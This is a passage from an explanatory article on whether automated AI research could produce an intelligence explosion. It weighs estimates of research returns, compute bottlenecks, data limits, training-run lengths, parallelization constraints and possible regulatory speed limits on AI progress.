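| 0.70 and 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times |
| 1.40 and 1.27 | 1.1 | 92% | 29 months | 2.2 times |
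| 1.40 and 1.40 | 1 | 100% | 41 months | the same |
| 1.40 and 1.56 | 0.9 | 111% | 65 months | 0.4 times |

At r = 0.9, progress slows, losing more than half its speed by the ninth doubling, so it never reaches ten times its present pace. But the change at r = 1 is gradual. In the first year, software quality would double about 2.9 times at r = 1.1 and 2.4 times at r = 0.9, so noisy measurements might not distinguish the two for quite a while.

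Eth and Davidson pointed out that progress could also be dramatic before it fizzled. The median estimate in Forethought's model is that full automation would immediately make software progress eight times faster. With that initial speedup, software quality would double about 11 times in the first year even at r = 0.9. The same 11 doublings would take more than four years at today's pace.

At the other extreme, Chan and colleagues' values imply that growth would become infinite after 19 months, less than two months after progress reaches ten times its present pace. The calculation reasonably illustrates what r = 1.39 means, but it is not a forecast.

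### Which way the errors push r

Counting papers and authors could make the estimate of r too high or too low, because useful ideas often come from outside the field being counted. The transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. If the number of uncounted researchers grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than the estimate assumes and the true r is higher, while faster growth would mean the true r is lower.

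Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI calculation probably underestimates r because it leaves out universities, whose ideas OpenAI uses but whose staff and computing power have grown more slowly. The paper counts, by contrast, leave out many people who train models at companies and don't publish. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year, compared with about 1.9-fold for authors in computer vision, so including them would probably lower r. Correcting both measures would bring the estimates closer together, perhaps somewhat above 1.

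The growth in computing power is a more serious objection to an explosion. While researchers made the progress behind these estimates, the computing power used to train AI was growing four- to fivefold a year. An estimate based on paper counts counts all the progress as the result of labour, including progress that required more chips. Some innovations, such as the transformer, also help much more at large scale. On a fixed stock of chips, r would therefore be lower than the historical figures.

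Ho and Whitfill show how much lower the returns to research, r, could be. Suppose that research output depends on experimental compute K and labour L in the form K^(2/3) × L^(1/3). If only labour grows, its effect is a third as strong, so the effective returns are r/3. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, which is enough by itself to make automated research slow down rather than speed up. The size of this adjustment depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which these data don't show.

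Another problem is that the estimates measure progress by training efficiency, but only gains in inference efficiency are sure to enlarge the automated workforce in proportion. The relevant r is higher than estimated if research improves inference efficiency faster than training efficiency, and lower if it does so more slowly. Measuring both kinds of gain would probably raise the estimates of r, because they may now count people who work on inference but leave out what those people achieve.

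Most estimates also leave out gains from post-training and from the software that lets models use tools. Including those gains would raise r, and they partly explain why the tenfold estimate for the whole process is so much higher than the threefold estimate for initial training. A fair comparison would also have to count the extra labour, including the work of writing example answers and building training environments, which would offset some of the increase in r.

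The growth law also treats smarter researchers only as additional researchers, which could make r too low. But Ho and Whitfill note that if A measured intelligence itself, it would probably have grown much more slowly than efficiency has, and r would be lower. They don't know which effect is larger.

Finally, automation could multiply an AI company's research labour a thousandfold, which is much faster growth than economists have tested the equation on. Limits on how much research can happen at once would then probably lower r.

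A METR test from July 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, gives some direct evidence that the returns to AI labour fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors achieve each 1% speed-up for roughly $2,500 worth of labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit within reach.

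If an automated workforce behaved like this, adding more copies would soon achieve almost nothing, and λ would be close to zero. But the agents' results come from a single run on one small, heavily optimised problem, and a more capable model might find improvements that these agents couldn't. The test is better evidence about spending more on the same model than about replacing it with a smarter one, and an intelligence explosion would involve both.

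### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have got most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They propose three kinds:

- **Separating data from algorithms.** Researchers could train models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, unless AI can also produce or select better data.
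- **Varying the computing budget.** Researchers would work on similar problems with randomly assigned amounts of computing power. If those with small budgets found nearly as many improvements, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle, and dividing r by three would be too pessimistic.
- **Testing improvements at larger scales.** Researchers would find improvements in small training runs and check whether they still work in large ones. If most do, automated researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.

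The scaling experiments are hard for outsiders to run, because a full test needs as much computing power as a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill also warn that good data won't help much if the growth law itself is wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much research labour and experimental compute teams receive. This would be expensive with human teams, so they propose using AI labour instead. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but they make such choices with real budgets.

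The version with AI labour comes closest to measuring what an automated workforce would do. A company could estimate λ for AI researchers within weeks by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model on the same number of chips and seeing how much the extra copies add. Measuring β would take longer, because the company would have to repeat the test as its software improved to see how much harder further improvements had become.

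## Whether progress can continue without more computing power and data

Theory rarely predicts whether a change to a neural network will help, so researchers have to run experiments. A thousand copies of an AI researcher running on a fixed set of chips would have to share those chips to test their ideas. If the number of experiments limits progress, adding researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

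Small experiments use little computing power, but their results can be misleading. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, training a model to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it works very well with much larger models.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing power in 2024, and that only 10% of that computing power went to final training runs. The $5 billion total is partly a projection, because it relies on figures OpenAI showed investors before the year ended.

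*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had published accounts before going public. Final runs took about 23% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data (training data that AI generates) and models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

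### How a fixed stock of chips limits speed

Economists often combine two inputs with a formula that keeps the elasticity of substitution, σ, constant. Applied to AI research, it is

R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here R is research output, K is experimental compute, L is human and AI labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Set K, L and R to 1 today, then let labour grow without limit while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks to zero. What remains is the highest speed that research can reach:

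ceiling = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With equal weights, 1/γ is 2. At σ ≈ 0.83 the exponent is 5, so unlimited labour makes research at most 2⁵ = 32 times faster. At σ ≈ 0.67 the exponent is 2, so research becomes at most 2² = 4 times faster.

Davidson works through the equal-weights case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for US manufacturing is about 0.7. The last column of this table gives compute a weight of two-thirds, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share of OpenAI's research spending.

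| σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling, two-thirds weight on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.67 | 3.8 times | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 6 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times | 8 times |
| 0.87 | 13 times | 100 times | 15 times |
| 1 | 32 times | none | none |

The weights matter a lot. At σ = 0.83, moving from equal weights to two-thirds on compute lowers the ceiling from 32 to 8.

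A ceiling on research output also changes what happens in the long run, because improvements keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for singular growth when AI can replace researchers and the stock of chips is fixed. In the notation of the growth law, they are:

- **If σ is above 1:** λ > β, the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.
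- **If σ is exactly 1:** (1−γ)λ > β. With a two-thirds weight on compute, r has to exceed 3.
- **If σ is below 1:** β < 0, which means that improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because it would let a fixed human staff produce an explosion without AI. So if σ is below 1, automated research on fixed chips would speed up at first and then slow down. The initial speedup could still be dramatic if the ceiling is 32, but hardly if it is 4.

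The stock of chips is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and AI companies' revenue helps pay for this growth. More chips raise the ceiling on research output in proportion, but once labour is abundant, output can grow only as fast as experimental compute. If experimental compute grew 2.5-fold a year and r were 1, software quality would eventually grow at the same rate, which is no faster than many estimates of its recent pace.

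### Two answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research itself. They inferred it from how companies respond to prices. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

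In the baseline version, σ is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. Because σ is well above 1, there would be no ceiling on progress.

Their other version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × (experimental compute / training compute)

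The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest training run is just as informative, x is 1,000. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending history can be read as evidence that AI companies can substitute computing power for staff, or that the two are hard to swap. Computing power got much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, which suggests substitution. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as each became more expensive, which suggests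 that they couldn't replace experiments with staff.

Better software doesn't remove the limit in the second version. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for training also lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, and the company's experiments then have to be informative about that model. The ratio of experimental to training compute therefore stays the same.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. For most companies and years, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but it changes. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final training run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's,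 while OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Even the baseline estimate is fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, though they say all their checks gave qualitatively similar results. The lower estimate is below the threshold of 1, but too close to it to establish which side the true value is on. With equal weights, it implies a ceiling of roughly 300, which would matter only late in an explosion.

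The most important question is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that if they do, the limited evidence suggests a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible, but they think nobody yet knows whether this is the case. Very small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results by training a series of small models and extending the trend. If automated researchers kept getting better at this, they could run more useful experiments on the same chips, though a one-time improvement wouldn't be enough to keep progress accelerating.

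### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

Davidson thinks the usual estimates of σ are weak evidence about AI research. They come from industries in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms redesign their production around whatever they have most of. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson suggests fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

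The estimates also describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its typical one. At σ = 0.71 with equal weights, that change alone would bring research to its maximum speed, and even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could not make it faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but this implication is hard to believe.

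Davidson therefore estimates σ by considering which maximum speed-ups are plausible. He finds a maximum below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because researchers with unlimited time could save so much computing power. They could design each experiment better, run it at a smaller scale, stop it as soon as the result was clear and make all the code more efficient. They could also look for improvements that need few experiments, such as better tools for finished models to use. Only one of these would have to work well. He concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of computing power would probably not matter much until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude.

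Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a low maximum speed of progress. The thought experiment with a tenth as many researchers as today doesn't refute this position. At σ = 0.71 and equal weights, the formula implies that progress would be four times slower with a tenth of the research labour, but only 2.4 times faster with ten times as much.

History is a better argument against a low σ. Suppose computing power per researcher has risen 1,000-fold and the two inputs matter equally today. If σ were 0.71, computing power would have accounted for 94% of the value of research inputs before that rise, and extra researchers would have been nearly useless. Companies should then have moved their spending toward staff as chips became plentiful. In Whitfill and Wu's data, spending moved toward computing power instead. This counts heavily against a low σ for raw computing power, but it isn't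 independent of their baseline estimate of 2.58, which comes from the same shift in spending.

The argument doesn't work against the version with near-frontier experiments. Companies have had to buy more computing power every year just to keep the number of such experiments from falling, so computing power for them never became plentiful. Davidson replies that the number fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. He argues that progress didn't slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

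That is good evidence against σ near zero. It is weaker evidence against a milder limit, because research staff grew rapidly over the same decade and may have made up for some of the loss. Part of the progress may also have come from the growth of training runs, and that growth would not happen on a fixed stock of chips.

### Innovations that need large training runs

An innovation is scale-dependent if it saves a larger proportion of computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, encountered scale dependence when they tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed.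 In most cases, it needed less than twice as much. All the improvements together, including the transformer itself, made training only about eight times more efficient than with an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gave a total gain of 3,360-fold:

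| Source of the gain | Improvement in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352-fold |
| Training smaller models on more data with the same computing power | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The second came from correcting OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study showed that the rule made models too large for their training data, a mistake that wasted more computing power as training runs grew.

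A company could therefore record rapid software progress without inventing anything. If it kept training larger models of the same modern design, their measured efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. On a fixed stock of chips, efficiency relative to an LSTM would also stop rising, and automated researchers would have to find new improvements to replace the gains that used to come from larger training runs.

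The transformer took research to invent, but much of its measured benefit came later, from increases in computing power. Epoch AI therefore thinks the estimates of r in the previous section may be drastically too high. However, its own estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year pushes r back up. It considers the net effect unclear, but leans toward thinking an explosion is less likely than it previously believed.

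Scale-dependent innovations are also hard to find. If an innovation barely helps in small experiments, or makes results worse, a company may never learn how it would perform in a large one. Automated researchers limited to small experiments might therefore reject an innovation as important as the transformer.

The evidence is still limited. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that their trend for LSTMs has to extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. Their experiments also leave out improvements in training data and everything after 2023, including training models to reason. Models improved a lot in 2025 although training compute grew little, and GPT-5 was better despite a smaller final training run. Larger training runs can't explain this progress, but OpenAI's spending on experiments rose at the same time.

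Automated researchers might get around the limit by finding innovations that work unusually well at the scale they already have, or many small ones that work at any scale. Epoch AI suspects that both are hard, because people would otherwise have found them already, but it doesn't rule out that far better researchers could find them.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. Epoch AI's review puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%. These are rough personal guesses about an extreme outcome, and a slower explosion would be more likely.

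### Whether AI can make its own data

Companies have trained language models on most of the useful text they can find. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. This matters less if the stock of chips is fixed, because training runs that don't get larger can't use much more text. A more lasting problem is that once a system is better than human experts, it may learn little from the example answers they write.

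Synthetic data can replace some human text. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the computing power used to train the teacher, but somebody had to train the teacher first. Epoch AI notes that distillation lets a company reach an existing level of ability with less computing power, but not a higher level on the same chips, so this kind of efficiency gain can't drive an intelligence explosion by itself.

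A model that learns from checked attempts in training environments can surpass its teachers, because it can find solutions that no person has shown it. AI research suits this method well, since an agent can change some training code, run it and measure whether the new model learns faster. Chan and colleagues expect fields such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. The attempts use computing power, so the method partly replaces a shortage of data with a greater need for chips.

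Better data may already explain much of what researchers call algorithmic progress. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, training DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than training GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Training data changed far more, from barely filtered web pages to carefully chosen and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks that companies care about. Companies also pay heavily for this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

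Filtering web text is unlikely to account for most of the gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the best new one reportedly achieved a tenfold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also think filtering provides a one-time boost. They are more optimistic about data for post-training, because companies are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments and AI could help build them.

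If better data drove much of the progress, automated research would also have to replace the people who write examples and build training environments. Epoch AI suggests that if it could, better environments might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion without larger training runs. That would weaken the objection that innovations depend on scale, unless better data also helps more at large scale.

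### What companies could disclose

Most of the missing numbers are in the companies' own accounts. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending between staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. These figures would show how much weight to give computing power in the ceiling formula. Yearly figures for experiments and final training runs would replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

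Cunningham and colleagues also ask for figures on the computing power used to train models since 2024, the computing power used in post-training, and spending on data. They want estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would test Gundlach and colleagues' result with less extrapolation. Researchers couldn't tell from spending figures alone how well labour can replace experiments, so the randomised trials they propose running on research teams would still be worthwhile.

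The most useful disclosure might be a company's record of how well its small experiments predicted results at full scale. For each improvement it adopted, the company could report the smallest experiment that showed the benefit and how much of that benefit remained in the final training run. It should also report improvements that failed at full scale, since a list of successes would make small experiments look too reliable. If experiments a thousandth the size of the final run usually predicted its results correctly in 2024, and experiments a millionth the size usually do now, a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less than Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies. But if the smallest reliable experiment has grown in step with the largest training run, millions of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

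## How fast each round of improvement can be and where it stops

Experiments and training runs take time as well as chips, but in the growth law every improvement adds to research effort immediately. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and argues that it determines whether AI progress could show singular growth, which means reaching infinity in a finite time.

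### Smooth growth and growth in rounds

Most feedback happens in steps. If a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the rise in volume well enough. A round of AI development can last months or years, and then the difference between stepwise and smooth growth matters.

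Take a system whose rate of improvement equals the square of its capability, so that dA/dt = A². If A starts at 1 and time is in years, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which is infinite after exactly one year. Now let the same system improve in yearly rounds, with each round adding what the system could achieve at its starting level:

A₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

Its capability at the start and after each of the first five years is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles every year, so this growth eventually overtakes any exponential. But A is finite on every date, because only finitely many rounds have happened by then and each added a finite amount.

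More frequent rounds bring the result closer to the smooth curve. After one year, capability A is 2 with a single round, 2.6 with two rounds and 6.9 with monthly rounds. It becomes infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into the year. The growth law with r above 1 gives infinite capability in a finite time because it allows infinitely many rounds. If rounds had a fixed length, an r above 1 would still make each round's percentage gain larger than the last, but capability would never become infinite.

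### Rounds that shrink toward zero

In Solomonoff's speed explosion, the rounds do shrink, because each doubling of computing speed halves the time needed for the next:

| Round | Length | Years since the start | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 2 times the original |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 | 4 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 times |
| 4 | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 times |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024 times |
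| 20 | 2 minutes | just under 4 | about 1 million times |

Nobody should expect infinite speed, even though infinitely many rounds fit into four years. As the last row shows, the AI systems would have two minutes in the twentieth round to design a new generation of chips, get them made and move onto them. If no round could take less than three months, computing speed would be 32 times the original at year 4 and would then grow at a steady exponential rate of 16-fold a year.

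The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the rounds don't have to halve in length for their total time to be finite. If the machines in round n are n² times as fast as those in the first, and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the rounds take 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) years, which grows without limit.

Ord turns this into a general theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of round n, and let ΔAₙ be the amount that it adds to capability. Growth is singular if and only if

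Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite

For A to become infinite in finite time, infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any fixed amount. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Suppose round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it passes 2,000 in under two years but never becomes infinite in finite time. If round n instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds just 1/n to A, then A reaches infinity after about 101 years.

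After 50 years, though, the second process would have added only about 69 to A, an increase the first process exceeds within two years. The theorem describes the eventual shape of a curve, so a process that fails its conditions could still be much faster than one that meets them over any period that people care about.

### The phases of a finite explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

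1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each round improves software quality by 50% and that automation shortens a round from a year to a month. Growth then rises from 1.5-fold to about 130-fold a year. Forethought's median estimate is that software can improve by 11 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, which would take just over five years at that rate.

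The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by about the same factor. Ord finds this plausible but doesn't derive it. If returns to research effort stayed above 1, each round's percentage gain would keep growing even after the rounds had stopped getting shorter. If returns fell below 1, progress would slow long before reaching a ceiling.

### How long real rounds take

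AI companies run several loops at once, at very different speeds:

| What the loop improves | Approximate length of a round |
|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as its prompts and tools | Seconds |
| The model itself, through a new initial training run | Months |
| The company's best released model | 1 to 2 years, as of early 2025 |
| The supply of chips | Years |
| The basic technology of chip-making | Up to decades |

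The fastest loops can change only a small part of the system. An AI agent could redesign its own tools every few seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model using the tools stays the same.

Hardware loops are slow and may be getting slower. Forethought describes two, one that improves chip technology and one that produces more chips, and points out that they could drive an intelligence explosion even if software alone could not. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the time it takes to get the next batch running. At OpenAI's pace of growth, that would delay a trillion-dollar stock of chips from around 2030 to around 2035.

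Training runs have been getting longer too. Epoch AI found that the time spent training frontier language models grew about 1.4-fold a year from 2020 to mid-2025. An explosion would need the opposite trend, and there is an economic reason to think that the current one will end. A company that starts a run later has less time before its release date, but can use better chips and algorithms. If g is the combined yearly growth rate of the two, in natural logarithms, the best length for a run is 1/g years. Epoch AI's figures are a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips for the price and a threefold improvement in algorithms:

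longest sensible run = 1 / (0.30 + 1.10) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

On the 2025 trend, frontier training runs would reach that length around May 2027.

The formula also implies that if algorithms improved ten times as fast while chips kept improving at their old pace, the longest sensible training run would fall to about a month, because a model that trained for longer would be out of date by the time it finished. Eth and Davidson likewise expect companies to choose much shorter runs during an intelligence explosion. On a fixed stock of chips, a shorter run uses less computing power, so better algorithms would have to make up the difference.

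Waiting can also take up most of the time at a much smaller scale. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent spent several weeks looking for better neural network designs. Its experiments were training or waiting in a queue for about 90% of that time, so even infinitely fast thinking would have shortened the project by only about 10%. More chips would have shortened the queue, and better judgment might have reduced the number of experiments.

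### Shortening the training run

Software improvements that make training more efficient can produce a more capable model, an equally capable one sooner, or a somewhat better model somewhat sooner. Eth and Davidson give the example of a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in training efficiency. A company could use a factor of three to cut the run to about 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a better model.

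Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author, Davidson, calls rough, estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Under its central assumptions, software has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole loop to go twice as fast, training time also has to halve, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

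Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay when acceleration is faster. Chan and colleagues' illustrative values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software quality. If retraining required one more doubling, the total would be 3.6, about 40% more. If the pace doubled after a single doubling of software quality, retraining would raise the number required from one to two.

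Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model in which companies have not shortened their training runs before full automation arrives. In this model, the time from full automation until capability becomes infinite depends heavily on the length of the first run:

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
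| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs get shorter first or AI improves a lot without retraining. Even the slower columns of the spreadsheet may overstate the speed, because it treats training as continuous, with improvements reaching the automated researchers smoothly. If a company had to finish each run before using the result, and runs had a minimum length, capability would never become infinite.

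Repeatedly improving an existing model through post-training could shorten a round. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual techniques such as fine-tuning, prompting and better tools often improved performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. But post-training is becoming slower as it accounts for more of models' new abilities. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long processes such as training runs would limit an explosion, and consider it unclear how far workarounds can go.

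### How much research can happen at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that at any moment there is a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up a round of improvement. Duplicating a research team doesn't double its output the way duplicating a factory does, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

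The growth law allows for some duplication through λ, but it also implies that each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

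Better tools could raise the limit. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for instance, the engineers could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes the software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In Trammell's model, effective research effort is the smaller of two quantities: the research labour available and the amount that current tools can put to use. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the tools improve:

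- If they keep up with the growth in research labour, the standard result holds and r above 1 means acceleration.
- If they improve more slowly than labour grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but more slowly.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

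An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion in this model, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to produce one. The estimates of r from past research don't measure the limit, because the human workforce probably grew too slowly to reach it.

Computation itself partly limits the speed of each round, because each step of a training run starts from the result of the one before. A company with a million times as many chips could run far more experiments but couldn't finish each one a million times sooner. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, applies the same idea to reasoning. It argues that language models had stopped improving on hard mathematics until they began writing out intermediate steps, which gave them more sequential computation.

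The rest of the limit comes from coordination, on which there is some evidence. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks, and raised the average best score on one optimisation puzzle by 21%. It didn't help on the task closest to AI R&D, improving the training of a small language model. On the puzzle, the parallel agents improved their score by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate didn't prevent such plateaus, but making them discard their working history and start afresh helped.

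Dividing up the work also helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents wrote low-level code for AI chips, and their code ran in 2% to 28% less time when they had specialised roles and shared their results than when they worked independently. This coordination can take few tokens. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agent that directed the others used at most 0.51% of the tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in a rival system.

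These experiments used small teams on narrow tasks, so they give little idea of how many agents a whole company could use. They do suggest that the limit depends on how the agents are organised and that companies can raise it fairly easily from its present level. Trammell expects automation to bring one large jump in the limit, because copies of a model may be much easier to coordinate than people. Developers could also raise it by making the copies think less alike. But there would still be a limit, and a workforce that kept multiplying would eventually reach it.

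Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to speed up the training of NanoGPT, the small language model that METR also used. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit rises, which no estimate of r can show.

### Time that people choose to add

People could also set a minimum length for each round. If a new model had to pass a two-week review before it could do research, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year. That would rule out singular growth, but not an explosion. If every round doubled capability, 26 rounds would multiply it by 67 million. With a six-month review, capability would only quadruple in a year.

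A review requirement limits the number of rounds but not the gain from each, and a company expecting a long wait would try to fit more improvements into the next model. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. Ord mentions similar speed limits, along with compulsory pauses when AI reaches certain capability levels.

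The timing of a review matters as much as its length, because a check before public release doesn't slow the loop if the company is already using the model for its own research. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test models before internal use, or work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants. They also want better ways to verify agreements to slow down, since each company or country would be tempted to cheat if it thought its rivals were cheating. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except the one it favoured.

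Even without a planned limit, public reaction might hold growth to a roughly steady rate. Eth and Davidson compare this to the Covid pandemic, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. People might similarly demand barriers when AI progress seemed too fast and want them removed when it seemed too slow. But governments could count Covid cases every day, whereas AI progress inside a company could accelerate a lot before anyone outside noticed.

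### Where an explosion would stop

Ord describes several ceilings that an explosion might reach. The first self-improving system might have flaws that stop its progress early. Even without such flaws, neural networks may have a maximum performance for a given amount of computing power that is far below what some other kind of algorithm could achieve. Silicon chips may similarly be far below the physical limits of computing.

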